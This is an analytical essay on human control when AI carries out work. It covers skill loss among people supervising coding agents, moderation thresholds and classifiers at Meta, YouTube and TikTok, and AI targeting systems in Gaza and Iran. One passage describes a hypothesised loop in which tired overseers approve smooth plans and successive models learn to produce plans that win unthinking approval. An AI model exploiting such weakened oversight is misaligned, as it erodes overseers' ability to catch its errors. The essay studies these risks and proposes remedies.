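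Of the 27 students with the agent, 25 at some point pasted in the requirements more or less as written. This is about as close as the experiment came to setting a goal and leaving the rest to the machine, and those students averaged 65 per cent on the questions. The nine who turned requirements into technical instructions averaged 74 per cent, although some students did both. The seven who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the six who let changes through by simply sending the next prompt. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average, which suggests that people learn less from reading the agent's work than from doing some of it themselves.

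The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model. A better model would probably write better code, but it is less obvious that students would learn more from using it. Students recognised that they understood less with the agent and still tended to prefer it.

### The study nobody has done

These experiments measured whether people could find a polyp, debug a program or explain their own code, not whether they chose good goals. In the web game the researchers supplied the goal, and in the colonoscopy studies everyone already agreed on it. The head of an endoscopy unit might still make good decisions about how long to allow for each patient, or whether detecting more growths justifies a longer waiting list, even if her own colonoscopy skills had declined.

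Existing data will not settle whether people keep the understanding needed to set goals when machines execute the tactics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled trials can measure how people form skills, but only in small groups, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which maps how developers supervise coding agents, leaves open how different ways of supervising affect developers' ability to keep their skills and understanding.

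A useful trial would recruit people who already direct AI agents, such as the heads of pricing or software teams. For six months, half would only set goals and review results, while the other half would also do the work by hand one day every two weeks. Both groups would then choose goals for the same unfamiliar situation. In some versions the obvious goal would be unattainable, and in others it would conflict with something the person had earlier said mattered more. Judges who did not know which group each person was in would score the choices against that person's stated priorities. They would also check how well each person had predicted what the agents could achieve.

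A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16/d² people, where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. A medium effect of 0.5 would require 64 people in each group, and the manual days would add up to about 830 working days. That is expensive for a university but not for a large software company. A remaining difficulty is that doing the work by hand might change what people care about. In the shop this could be an improvement, since an owner who sets some prices herself might discover sooner that she objects to charging her regulars more.

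### Ministers, chief executives and generals

Large organisations could not function if setting goals required skill in the work. Ministers run health services without being able to perform surgery, chief executives approve products they could not build, and generals command pilots, engineers and surgeons. Ferris and Bonilla's healthcare platform is a small modern example, since its operator decided what to build without being able to read the code.

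Delegation also gives people time to think. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning more during emergencies inside the aircraft when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they were free to think about the problem. But in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, they planned in less depth under autopilot, perhaps because it was already handling those conditions. This suggests that delegating helps a principal think about other matters, but not about the work she has delegated. The shop owner would then think more about where to open a second shop, but less about how to treat regular customers.

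This is a strong argument against requiring skill from everyone who sets goals. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the other two losses, because a minister who did not know how long patients were waiting, or what a hospital could do about it, would set poor targets. Executives get that knowledge from sources that automation may also change.

People who set goals get some of their understanding from having done the work themselves. Generals began as junior officers, and many chief executives rose through the business they run. Bainbridge noted a worry that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. The loss of this experience would take a long time to show. Suppose people do hands-on work for ten years and then supervise for 25, with promotions spread evenly. If machines took over all the hands-on work today, every supervisor for the next ten years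 would still have done some of it, and the organisation could conclude from a successful decade that it had nothing to worry about. But after 20 years, 40 per cent of supervisors would never have done the work, and after 35 years no supervisor would have done it.

Executives without such a past rely more on advisers who disagree. A health minister hears from doctors, the treasury, patients' groups and the opposition, and can learn a lot from where they contradict each other. This should survive automation better, because patients will still know how long they waited. But advisers who once did their own analysis may all come to ask copies of the same model, and the minister could then learn less from their agreement than before.

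People who set goals rely on staff who have done the work, and this is the support most at risk. A minister can ask a hospital manager whether a target is realistic, and the manager can ask a ward sister. If junior staff only supervise agents, they may pass the question to an agent, and the minister will mistake the agent's answer for the judgement of experienced staff.

A manager may also find it hard to tell which of her staff still know the work. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students with less background knowledge produced first versions as accurate as those of stronger students when they had the agent, but they did worse on questions about the code. If she promotes people on the quality of what they deliver, she could fill the senior posts without noticing that she is no longer selecting for understanding.

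Machines can replace some of this knowledge. An owner who doubts whether a pricing goal is feasible can have the software try it on 50 products for a week, which may teach her more than a clerk's opinion. This works where trials do little damage and can be reversed, as is often true in software and rarely in war. She must still think of running the trial and recognise a bad result that does not appear in the revenue figures. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject. The data are observational and come from the company itself, but they fit the idea that knowledge of a field remains useful to someone who only gives instructions.

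### Practice, rotation and raw cases

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how the damage could worsen with each new model. Tired supervisors approve plans that read smoothly, developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality when they train the next model, and that model becomes better at producing plans that people approve without thinking. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

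Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, compulsory breaks, and shifts that divide long periods of oversight among several people. They would also plant known errors to see whether supervisors catch them, and have supervisors rest or retrain after a run of misses. They draw on decades of research into automation, but they have not tested the remedies together or estimated their cost.

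The time estimates below assume an eight-hour day, a 40-hour week and 220 working days a year. The amounts of practice are only examples, since nobody knows how much is enough.

| Remedy | Example | Share of working time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | One month a year doing the work by hand | 8% | Mitchell and colleagues propose it; no trial on goal-setting |
| Scheduled manual operation | One hour in each shift | 12.5% | Bainbridge suggests it; the Polish results are discouraging, the Norwegian ones more hopeful |
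| Exercises | Four days a year, plus the cost of building them | 2% | Bainbridge reports uses and limits in fault-finding |
| Raw cases | Deciding 40 cases a week, at 30 seconds each | 1% | Indirect, from Balepur and colleagues |

People working by hand still produce something, so the hours they spend on it overstate what is lost. But the practice will be harder to keep up than those hours suggest, because as agents improve, a person could direct more work in the hour she spends doing a little of it herself. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that people who did not use AI tools would fall behind those who did, and a company might reason the same way about its competitors.

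Rotation seems most useful for juniors, because it maintains a supply of people with hands-on experience whom a principal can ask. Since not everyone has to stay skilled, a company could keep a small group in regular hands-on work and change its members each year, so that experience spreads slowly through the staff. But a month in the group would do little to keep someone aware of the current situation the following spring.

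Manual work during each shift is better for awareness, and Bainbridge thought a short period might be enough. If that was impractical, she recommended practice on simulators. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a crude simulator, but they need an accurate and expensive one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has imagined, so she wanted operators to practise general strategies instead of set responses. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice from real failures.

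An exercise for a principal would have to make her choose between goals. The shop owner might learn that her main supplier has doubled its prices, and have an hour to decide whether to protect her profit margins, her regular customers or her product range. She should then see some consequences of her choice, even if a colleague has to invent them, so that she doesn't simply accept plans as the *Mosaic Warfare* players did.

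Looking directly at raw cases is the least demanding remedy, and probably the best place for a principal with little time to start. But reading them may not be enough. Bainbridge observed that operators who had to log readings could write the numbers down without noticing what they were. The owner would learn more by spending 20 minutes a week setting 40 prices herself before looking at the software's. If her prices and the software's usually differ by about £1 in either direction, she would need around 40 weeks to detect an average overcharge of five pence, but she might understand much sooner why she disagreed about the wedding glasses.

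All these remedies depend on people working unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter warnings, and the researchers moved to another platform where they could record screens. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing output targets that reward people for skipping careful work. A company that schedules manual days would probably also need to remove such targets and check that people worked unaided.

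## Comparing written and enforced rules in content moderation

Online platforms publish their rules and counts of the posts they remove, so outsiders can compare the written rules with at least some of the rules they actually enforce. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, people write the rules and software applies them to far more posts than those people could read. The Oversight Board, an independent group of human rights experts that reviews some of Meta's decisions, reports in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) that machines now make most moderation decisions.

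The company is the principal in this case. Its users don't set the strategy, but they have to rely on the stated policy when they decide what to post.

### One post, from rule to appeal

An Instagram user posted a picture to raise awareness of breast cancer, as part of a campaign popular in Brazil. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules generally prohibited these but allowed them for educational or medical purposes, so the post was within the rules. A classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, removed it anyway. Meta had trained the classifier to find nudity, and it did not take into account the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the picture.

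The table follows such a picture through a typical process. The scores and some of the details are invented.

| Step | What happens | How the rule can change |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The company bans nudity except for education or medicine | The writers leave "educational" undefined |
| Reviewer guidance | Managers explain how to recognise the exception | Reviewers accept a hospital's picture but not a patient's |
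| Training labels | People mark sample pictures as allowed or banned | They see no captions, so the exception disappears |
| Classifier score | The program rates the picture 0.93 for nudity | It can't read the Portuguese text |
| Threshold | Software acts on any score above 0.90 | A lower number bans more pictures |
| Action | Software removes the picture, hides it from recommendations or penalises the account | A doubtful case brings the same penalty as a clear one |
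| Appeal | A person or program looks again | The same classifier makes the same mistake |

A written rule can change in enforcement even if nobody disagrees with it. The people labelling pictures could follow their instructions exactly and still train a classifier that does not account for the medical exception.

In July 2021, at the Board's urging, Meta improved its detection of text in pictures. Over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, but the number suggests that the breast cancer picture was not an isolated mistake.

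### A threshold is a policy

*An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) explains the terms engineers use for a classifier's performance. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct. The threshold is the minimum confidence score at which the platform acts on a post, and raising it usually improves precision but lowers recall.

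Suppose people upload 10 million posts and 1 per cent of them, or 100,000, break a rule.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 80,000 (80%) | 50,000 (50%) |
| Permitted posts removed | 49,500 (0.5%) | 4,950 (0.05%) |
| Total removed | 129,500 | 54,950 |
| Precision | 62% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The written rule is the same in both columns, but someone who obeys it is ten times as likely to lose a post under the low threshold. A company could call either setting 99 per cent accurate, because most posts break no rule and leaving them up counts as a correct decision. Kayyali warns that platforms can quote such a figure without explaining which measure they mean.

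Moving from the high threshold to the low one removes 30,000 more rule-breaking posts and 44,550 more permitted ones, or about three permitted posts for every two that break the rules. Whoever makes that change accepts this trade-off, which might be reasonable for stopping death threats but not for stopping mild insults. Accepting it is a choice of priorities, and so part of the strategy, even if an engineer makes it while tuning a filter.

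The effect of a threshold also depends on what people post, so it can change without anyone adjusting the setting. If only 0.1 per cent of posts broke the rule and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the low threshold would remove 8,000 rule-breaking posts and almost 50,000 permitted ones. About six in seven removals would then be mistakes.

In 2023, early in the war between Israel and Hamas, Meta temporarily lowered the classifier scores at which it removed posts from Israel and Gaza. The change covered every language and applied to its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. According to the Oversight Board, fewer harmful posts escaped removal, but Meta also removed a great many posts that broke no rule. One of these, the subject of the Board's Al-Shifa Hospital case, contained footage of a strike during Israeli operations in Gaza. Meta decided both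 the removal and the user's appeal by the classifier's score, without human review.

People did set the policy in this episode, since someone at Meta chose the lower numbers and that choice changed what happened. But users could not have learned from the published rules that Meta was now enforcing them more strictly in one region. The company also seems to have been poor at finding its own mistakes. It had removed a video of hostages being taken from Israel, and restored it only after the Board selected the case. Even then, Meta put the video behind a warning screen and kept it out of recommendations, which cut its audience but would not show up in a count of removals.

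### YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025

YouTube faced a similar choice in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers away from their offices. It relied more on automated removal and said it would accept more mistakes in areas such as child safety and violent extremism to leave fewer harmful videos online. By YouTube's count, removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter to about 11 million in the second. Appeals roughly doubled, to about 325,000, and about half succeeded, up from a quarter before. In September the company began handing more of the work back to people.

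Successful appeals therefore rose about fourfold while removals nearly doubled, which suggests that YouTube was enforcing a stricter rule than it had written. The figures can't show how much of the change came from thresholds. People may have posted different videos during lockdown, YouTube added rules on medical misinformation that spring, and most people who lose a video never appeal.

Meta moved in the opposite direction on 7 January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its policies on subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Anyone could compare the old and new wording of the policies. But as Kayyali points out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also announced changes in enforcement that received less attention. Filters that had scanned for any violation would now concentrate on illegal and severe ones, and Meta would wait for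 a user's report before acting on the rest. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

The same insult can stay online for different reasons. Meta may have rewritten the rule to permit it. The rule may still ban it, but nobody reported it. Or a filter may have scored it at 0.92 just after the threshold for removal rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Only the rewritten rule would be visible in the published rules.

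Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half by the first quarter of 2025, and that bullying and violent content had become slightly more common on Facebook. A higher threshold should produce roughly these results, but they are weak evidence about the threshold alone. If Meta stops banning a kind of post, leaving it up no longer counts as a mistake, and if it removes fewer posts, it has fewer removals to get wrong. Meta could separate the effect of the threshold from that of the rule changes by running the old and new thresholds on the same sample of posts and judging the results under both versions of the rules.

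### Penalties, copies and appeals

The rule a platform enforces can accidentally differ from the one it wrote, even when the written rule prohibits death threats. In the case described in the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta's rules plainly prohibited both, but the company did not review them promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her complaint. Meta then removed a different post, which had called her a "whore". It identified the threats and permanently disabled the account only after a second escalation.

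The Board agreed with the ban but noted that a user without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse. For a time, the policy in effect was that a threatened journalist needed to know someone at the company. Probably no one at Meta would have approved that policy.

The Board also found that Meta's published account of its penalties was inconsistent. On one page, a user could be blocked from posting for 30 days after five strikes, or recorded violations, and on another after ten, so there was no single written rule to compare with the enforced one. Neither page described Meta's practice on Instagram. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend accounts there and only stops them from broadcasting live. It had done this ten times to the account that threatened the journalist, although the threats were in ordinary posts.

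Penalties can also change while the rules about posts stay the same, as when Meta let Facebook users remove a strike for a first violation that was not severe by taking a short course. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, written for Meta, reports that more than 7.1 million users became eligible to do this over three months.

An appeal should catch some earlier errors. More than 750 people submitted comments on the account-ban case, and many complained that Meta had disabled their accounts for reasons they didn't understand or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Oversight Board treats these complaints as anecdotal, but it concludes that an appeal is not effective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs.

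A successful appeal may restore a post without changing the enforced rule. Meta keeps banks of pictures and videos that reviewers have already ruled on, and software uses them to act on any copies. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, and the software removed it wherever it appeared. The Oversight Board found that 215 users appealed and 98 per cent of them won, but each successful appeal restored only one post, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The appeals gave Meta evidence that the rule it was enforcing was wrong, but nobody acted on them as a group.

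### What the platforms' totals leave out

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content*. Automated systems acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content before any person had reviewed it. Social Media Today reports about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them automated. It also reports that TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and has since cut that number significantly, despite adding 64 in the latest period.

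TikTok said that 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today. If that rate held for every automated removal, about 2.5 million were not confirmed, or nearly 14,000 a day. The percentage does not cover harmful posts that the software missed. It also depends on how the people checking the decisions understood the rule. If their guidance had drifted from the published rule, they would have confirmed decisions that matched the guidance instead of the published rule.

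Comparisons over time are harder still. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals under its Community Guidelines in the first half of that year, with 99.2 per cent accuracy. The later total of 112 million covers more kinds of rule and includes comments for the first time, so the increase does not mean that TikTok became four times as strict. The European Commission notes that platforms now use a common format, which first appeared in reports published in February 2026. This should make platforms easier to compare.

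TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175.3 million for the next quarter. Removals fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5 per cent of uploads. An outsider with only the totals could not tell whether users had posted fewer banned videos or TikTok had rewritten a rule or raised a threshold.

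Other platforms also rely heavily on software. *Trading nuance for scale* examined 439 million moderation decisions from eight large platforms and found that the platforms had enforced the vast majority automatically and uniformly across Europe. Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that gives them a right to do so. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the decisions appealed. People presumably appeal more often when they think they are right, so this figure isn't the error rate for all decisions.

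The Commission also found that 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. Very few were decisions to remove content reported as illegal. Companies are therefore largely free to change most of the rules they enforce, and could put a policy change in writing when they wanted one.

### Equally accurate classifiers that remove different posts

Two classifiers can have the same recall and precision and still treat individual users very differently. At the high threshold in the earlier example, each would catch half of the 100,000 rule-breaking posts and wrongly remove 4,950 permitted ones. In the extreme case, each could remove 54,950 posts with 91 per cent precision without the two having a single removal in common. Real classifiers overlap far more, but a company cannot tell how much by comparing only their average scores.

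Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of disagreement in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They trained language models to detect toxic posts and varied the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training and has no connection to any policy. The models performed similarly well on average, but for about 30 per cent of the posts tested, the decision could change with the seed. The models sometimes disagreed even about posts on which all the human annotators had agreed. Arbitrary decisions were more common for posts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for posts labelled as misogynistic or misandrist.

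The models in this experiment were small by present standards, and collections of toxic posts probably contain more borderline cases than an ordinary feed, so the 30 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for a whole platform. The finding that a meaningless number can determine who may speak seems more likely to remain true. A company could reduce the problem by having several models vote, though this would take more computing time and the majority could still be wrong.

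In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems from different suppliers. They built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining stock phrases, most of them hateful, with the names of 125 groups, and had each system score them. Average scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for a moderation service from Mistral, a French AI company. The systems were not matched for accuracy, and a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in each. A platform could offset some of the difference by choosing a separate threshold for each system.

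It could not offset all of it, because the systems also rank groups differently. Mistral's service gave hateful sentences about Christians and about "woke people" similar average scores, 0.97 and 0.94. OpenAI's moderation service gave them 0.81 and 0.42. At a threshold of 0.6, Mistral's service would tend to flag both kinds of sentence, while OpenAI's would tend to flag only those about Christians.

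The systems also differed over slurs in friendly sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even when the sentence praised the group, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment. A platform that changed supplier to save money might also change whether members of a group could use a reclaimed slur about themselves. These models are old now, and the researchers deliberately gave them no definition of hate speech, so systems given the platform's own definition might agree more.

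### Giving the model the written policy

In older moderation systems, policy experts wrote a rule and engineers turned it into labelled examples for training a classifier. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla and colleagues, 2025) describes newer systems that put the policy text in a language model's prompt, sometimes with examples of permitted and forbidden posts. Someone could add a sentence allowing pictures that teach people the symptoms of breast cancer, and it could take effect the same day without retraining.

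Putting the written policy in the model's prompt helps people keep control of strategy, because their words affect decisions more directly and the rule can no longer change through training labels. But the model still has to interpret the text, and any examples in the prompt influence that interpretation, as labels did. If both examples of permitted medical pictures come from hospitals, the model may reject a patient's own photograph. Replacing the model with a newer version could also change how it interprets the same policy. The platform must still decide how confident the model has to be before software removes a post.

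*Policy-as-Prompt* argues that this approach requires closer collaboration between policy experts and engineers. This could help if the people responsible for a rule see how a model applies it before it goes live. But whoever is best at prompting the model could also end up choosing the final wording.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that this approach is insufficient because the meaning of a post depends on context, time and intention, and that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's broader values. A prompt can record what a community decided about reclaimed slurs, but people still have to debate the issue, and debate it again when usage changes.

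### Whether human moderators kept closer to the rules

Human moderators also changed policy through how they applied it, as Lipsky's street-level officials did, and no company could have listed what each moderator counted as a joke or a threat. An automated system's threshold is a number that someone can write down, test and change in a minute. On this view, automation didn't create the gap between written and enforced rules, and may have made it easier to measure.

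The Oversight Board's cases partly support this. A person put the Colombian cartoon into the bank. In the account-ban case, the Board worried that factors as broad as "user behavior and recent activity" could lead reviewers to different outcomes from the same information. When Meta improved its handling of text in pictures, the correction applied across Instagram, which would have been hard to achieve by retraining thousands of people.

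The argument is convincing with regard to the company's own control. Its leaders can know more about the policy in effect than they could when it consisted of reviewers' habits, provided that someone measures it and tells them. But software repeats a mistake everywhere, as it did with the cartoon, whereas an appeal against one reviewer's decision may reach a colleague who reads the rule differently. Classifiers can also introduce new errors, as Gomez and colleagues found with posts on which every human annotator had agreed.

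Users gain much less from this visibility, because only the company can see the number. When a human reviewer removes a post, the user can at least argue about what the rule means. But a user who loses a post because of a random seed has no way to find that out, and arguing about the rule would not address it.

A company could narrow the gap between its written and enforced rules by requiring the person responsible for a written rule to approve its threshold as well, after seeing how many permitted posts it is likely to remove for each harmful one. Publishing the exact threshold would be riskier, because some users would use it to test how far they could go. Users already write "unalive" for death and misspell words to get past filters. Publishing the expected number of wrongly removed posts would help those users less, and everyone else would learn much more from it about the rule that applies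 to them.

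## Judging who directs a military campaign fought at machine speed

Armies that use AI to find targets also apply written rules through scores and thresholds, but they publish much less about it than Meta or TikTok do. A targeting system combines phone records, drone video, satellite pictures and other intelligence, suggests people or places to attack, and may rank them. Officers then decide which suggestions to accept. A government can therefore truthfully say that people approve every strike, while outsiders still can't tell who is directing the campaign.

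### From the war aim to the strike

Suppose a government goes to war to stop rocket fire from across its border. People then choose many settings that look like details before a bomb falls.

| Step | A setting that looks technical | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | The figure leaders watch each morning, such as rockets fired or targets destroyed | Whether the war can end when the rockets stop |
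| Campaign plan | The order in which software ranks targets | Whether launchers, commanders or factories come first |
| Target categories | The signs that count as membership of an armed group | Whom the army treats as a fighter |
| Accepted civilian harm | The highest estimate of civilian deaths allowed per strike | How many bystanders' lives a target is worth |
| Machine nomination | The minimum score, and the oldest data the system may use | How many mistaken names reach the list |
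| Human approval | The time and information each reviewer gets | Whether a reviewer could find a mistake |
| Strike | The weapon and hour the software suggests first | Who else is likely to be there |

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that commanders exercise control mainly through such settings. If a commander authorises a system to engage certain categories of target within set limits, and it stays within them, he has delegated only the execution. As people lose the time to react during a strike, responsibility moves "upstream" into the rules of engagement. This defends the proposal well, but only if the commander understands what his settings do.

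Choosing the minimum score involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing a moderation threshold. If a system's scores are accurate, between one in ten and one in five of the people added by lowering the minimum from 90 per cent to 80 do not belong to the armed group.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Legal qualification concerns what kinds of people and objects an army may attack, so it is plainly a matter of policy. But a classifier can also change policy by giving weight to a sign that nobody would have written into the rules, such as being a man of military age.

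### Gaza since 2023

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) were using AI before the war that began in October 2023. *Algorithmic targeting* (Ismailovic, 2025) quotes a senior intelligence officer who called AI a "power multiplier" in an 11-day conflict with Hamas in 2021. Two systems have since become notorious. Gospel reportedly suggests mainly buildings as targets, and Lavender scores individual people.

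The Israeli position is that these systems support human judgement. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, commanders have the final say, and the intelligence directorate's procedure requires a trained and authorised human analyst to identify every target. JUSTICE also says a commander should look at the underlying sensor data, the dates of the images and the intercepted communications before applying his own professional discretion. This account of how approval should work is weak evidence of how it worked in the first weeks of the war.

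Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes the best-known allegations, which come from the Israeli magazine +972 and the Guardian. The War College writers repeat some of them in their Modern War Institute article, saying that Lavender flagged anyone it rated 90 per cent likely to belong to a terrorist group, and that an analyst then spent an average of twenty seconds on each case, often checking only that the target was a man. Muhanad Seloom, in War on the Rocks' *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (2025), gives twenty seconds as the shortest approval time that whistleblowers described, which is a much weaker claim. He also relays reports that the rules allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The official procedure and the whistleblowers' accounts could both be accurate, since an analyst can formally identify a target in twenty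 seconds.

Seloom counts 15,000 strikes in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. One person spending twenty seconds on each could have approved them all in under two and a half hours a day, and 27 people on eight-hour shifts could have spent half an hour on each. The real workload must have been larger, because reviewers also see targets that nobody attacks, and some targets move before a long review ends. Even so, a modern army could probably have found the staff. If reviews did take only twenty seconds, the machine's speed doesn't fully explain why, because someone also chose or allowed such short reviews.

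*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. The army chose that priority, and it could have used the same tools to put accuracy first.

### Iran in 2026

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and more of the evidence about it is official. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included over 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air defence and 1,450 industrial targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

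They used the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes public demonstrations of it. On one screen, a user selects a target that the software has marked, compares the forces that could attack it by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. Klare adds that commanders can have the system rank targets by strategic importance, and that after an attack it can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Such ranking comes close to choosing a strategy, unless a person has first told the system what matters.

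Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, RTÉ reported. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. The Decoder summarises press reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. A count of the suggestions officers rejected would be better evidence of how much control they had than the admiral's assurance, but no such count seems to be public.

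On the first day, a cruise missile strike destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare describes a preliminary American assessment that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. He also writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but elsewhere he says AI's role is unclear. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

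The age of the maps mattered more than the quality of any algorithm. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that part of the danger comes from procedures that rely on incomplete or outdated data. An army that plans 1,000 strikes in a day has little time to discover that a barracks has become a school. Choosing to attack at that pace before updating the maps was a decision about risk, even if nobody described it that way to a minister.

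Political leaders set some of the limits openly. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "no stupid rules of engagement", according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. The Pentagon also disputed limits set by Anthropic, whose language model ran inside Maven. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

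### Whether a long list of targets leads to attrition

Attrition means wearing an enemy down by destroying his people and equipment faster than he can replace them. Governments sometimes choose it. The worry about AI is that, by supplying so many targets, it could push a campaign toward attrition whatever its leaders intended.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the most careful version of this argument, which he developed with Yuval Shany. The laws of war permit an army to attack lawful targets but do not require it to attack them all. Armies hold back for moral, practical or operational reasons, and because they can't find or reach every target. In his example, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could identify 50 in a day. An army that had attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, partly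 because it lacked capacity, could then move closer to the legal limit. He stresses that the argument is theoretical and not based on data.

The argument becomes clearer if we ask what holds the number of strikes down. Roughly, it is whichever of four numbers is smallest:

strikes = min(targets found, targets the rules allow, strikes the force can carry out, strikes leaders want)

A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not limit deaths across a campaign, because the total also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose an air force can carry out 20 strikes a day, or 7,300 a year, and its leaders have set no limit on the number of strikes. If its analysts find 100 lawful targets a year, it can carry out at most 100 strikes. If software finds 50 a day, it can carry out all 7,300, though nobody has changed its aim, rules or capacity. If the rules allow up to five civilian deaths per strike,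 the maximum they permit in a year rises from 500 to 36,500.

Strategy ought to determine the fourth number. Leaders who have decided what would count as enough can ignore the rest of the list. If they haven't, the number will depend on the supply of targets or bombs.

The rival explanation is that leaders chose attrition and used the machines to carry it out. Seloom describes the Gaza campaign as one of automation, scale and attrition, but he attributes much of the harm to permissive rules of engagement rather than to AI. He sees the systems as perfecting an older doctrine of deterrence through heavy firepower. Israel's 2008–09 campaign killed about 1,400 Palestinians, roughly 773 of them civilians, and its 2014 campaign killed about 2,251, including 1,462 civilians. The war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 had killed more than 67,000 by October 2025, though details of the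 count remain disputed. The difference can't simply be attributed to machines, because this war lasted far longer and the attack had changed what Israeli leaders wanted.

The Iran figures don't fit a simple version of the supply argument, because the daily number of strikes fell to between a third and half of its opening level even though Maven could produce new target lists in minutes. This doesn't prove that leaders set the pace. Planners had probably prepared many of the opening targets long before, and a shortage of munitions or of targets worth hitting could also have slowed the campaign.

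Most likely, leaders in Gaza's war adopted permissive rules and the machines removed a shortage of targets that would have limited the number of strikes under those rules. If the reported ceiling on civilian deaths is accurate, lowering it would have stopped many strikes however long the target list was, so the leaders' choices still changed what happened, which is the first condition for having kept strategy. It is harder to say whether they understood how many strikes their rules would now permit. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a war with this much enmity would have been less destructive without AI.

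He and Shany suggest presuming that AI-assisted strikes are unlawful above a fixed number of civilian deaths, or allowing them only against high-value targets. He concedes that a defender might respond by placing more fighters among civilians. Seloom would lower the permitted number of deaths whenever the data are old or the model's confidence is low. These proposals would force someone with political authority to choose the numbers, and having that person make the choice may matter as much as which numbers they choose.

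### Whether an army can confine AI to tactics

The War College writers would keep people central at the strategic level but accept machine-led teams below it. They use Lavender as a warning, writing that it may have produced the effects the army wanted, but that calculations about how to end the war and build peace were probably absent. This example is awkward for their proposal because Lavender is the kind of machine-led system they expect at the lower levels, and by their account it displaced the strategic thinking above it.

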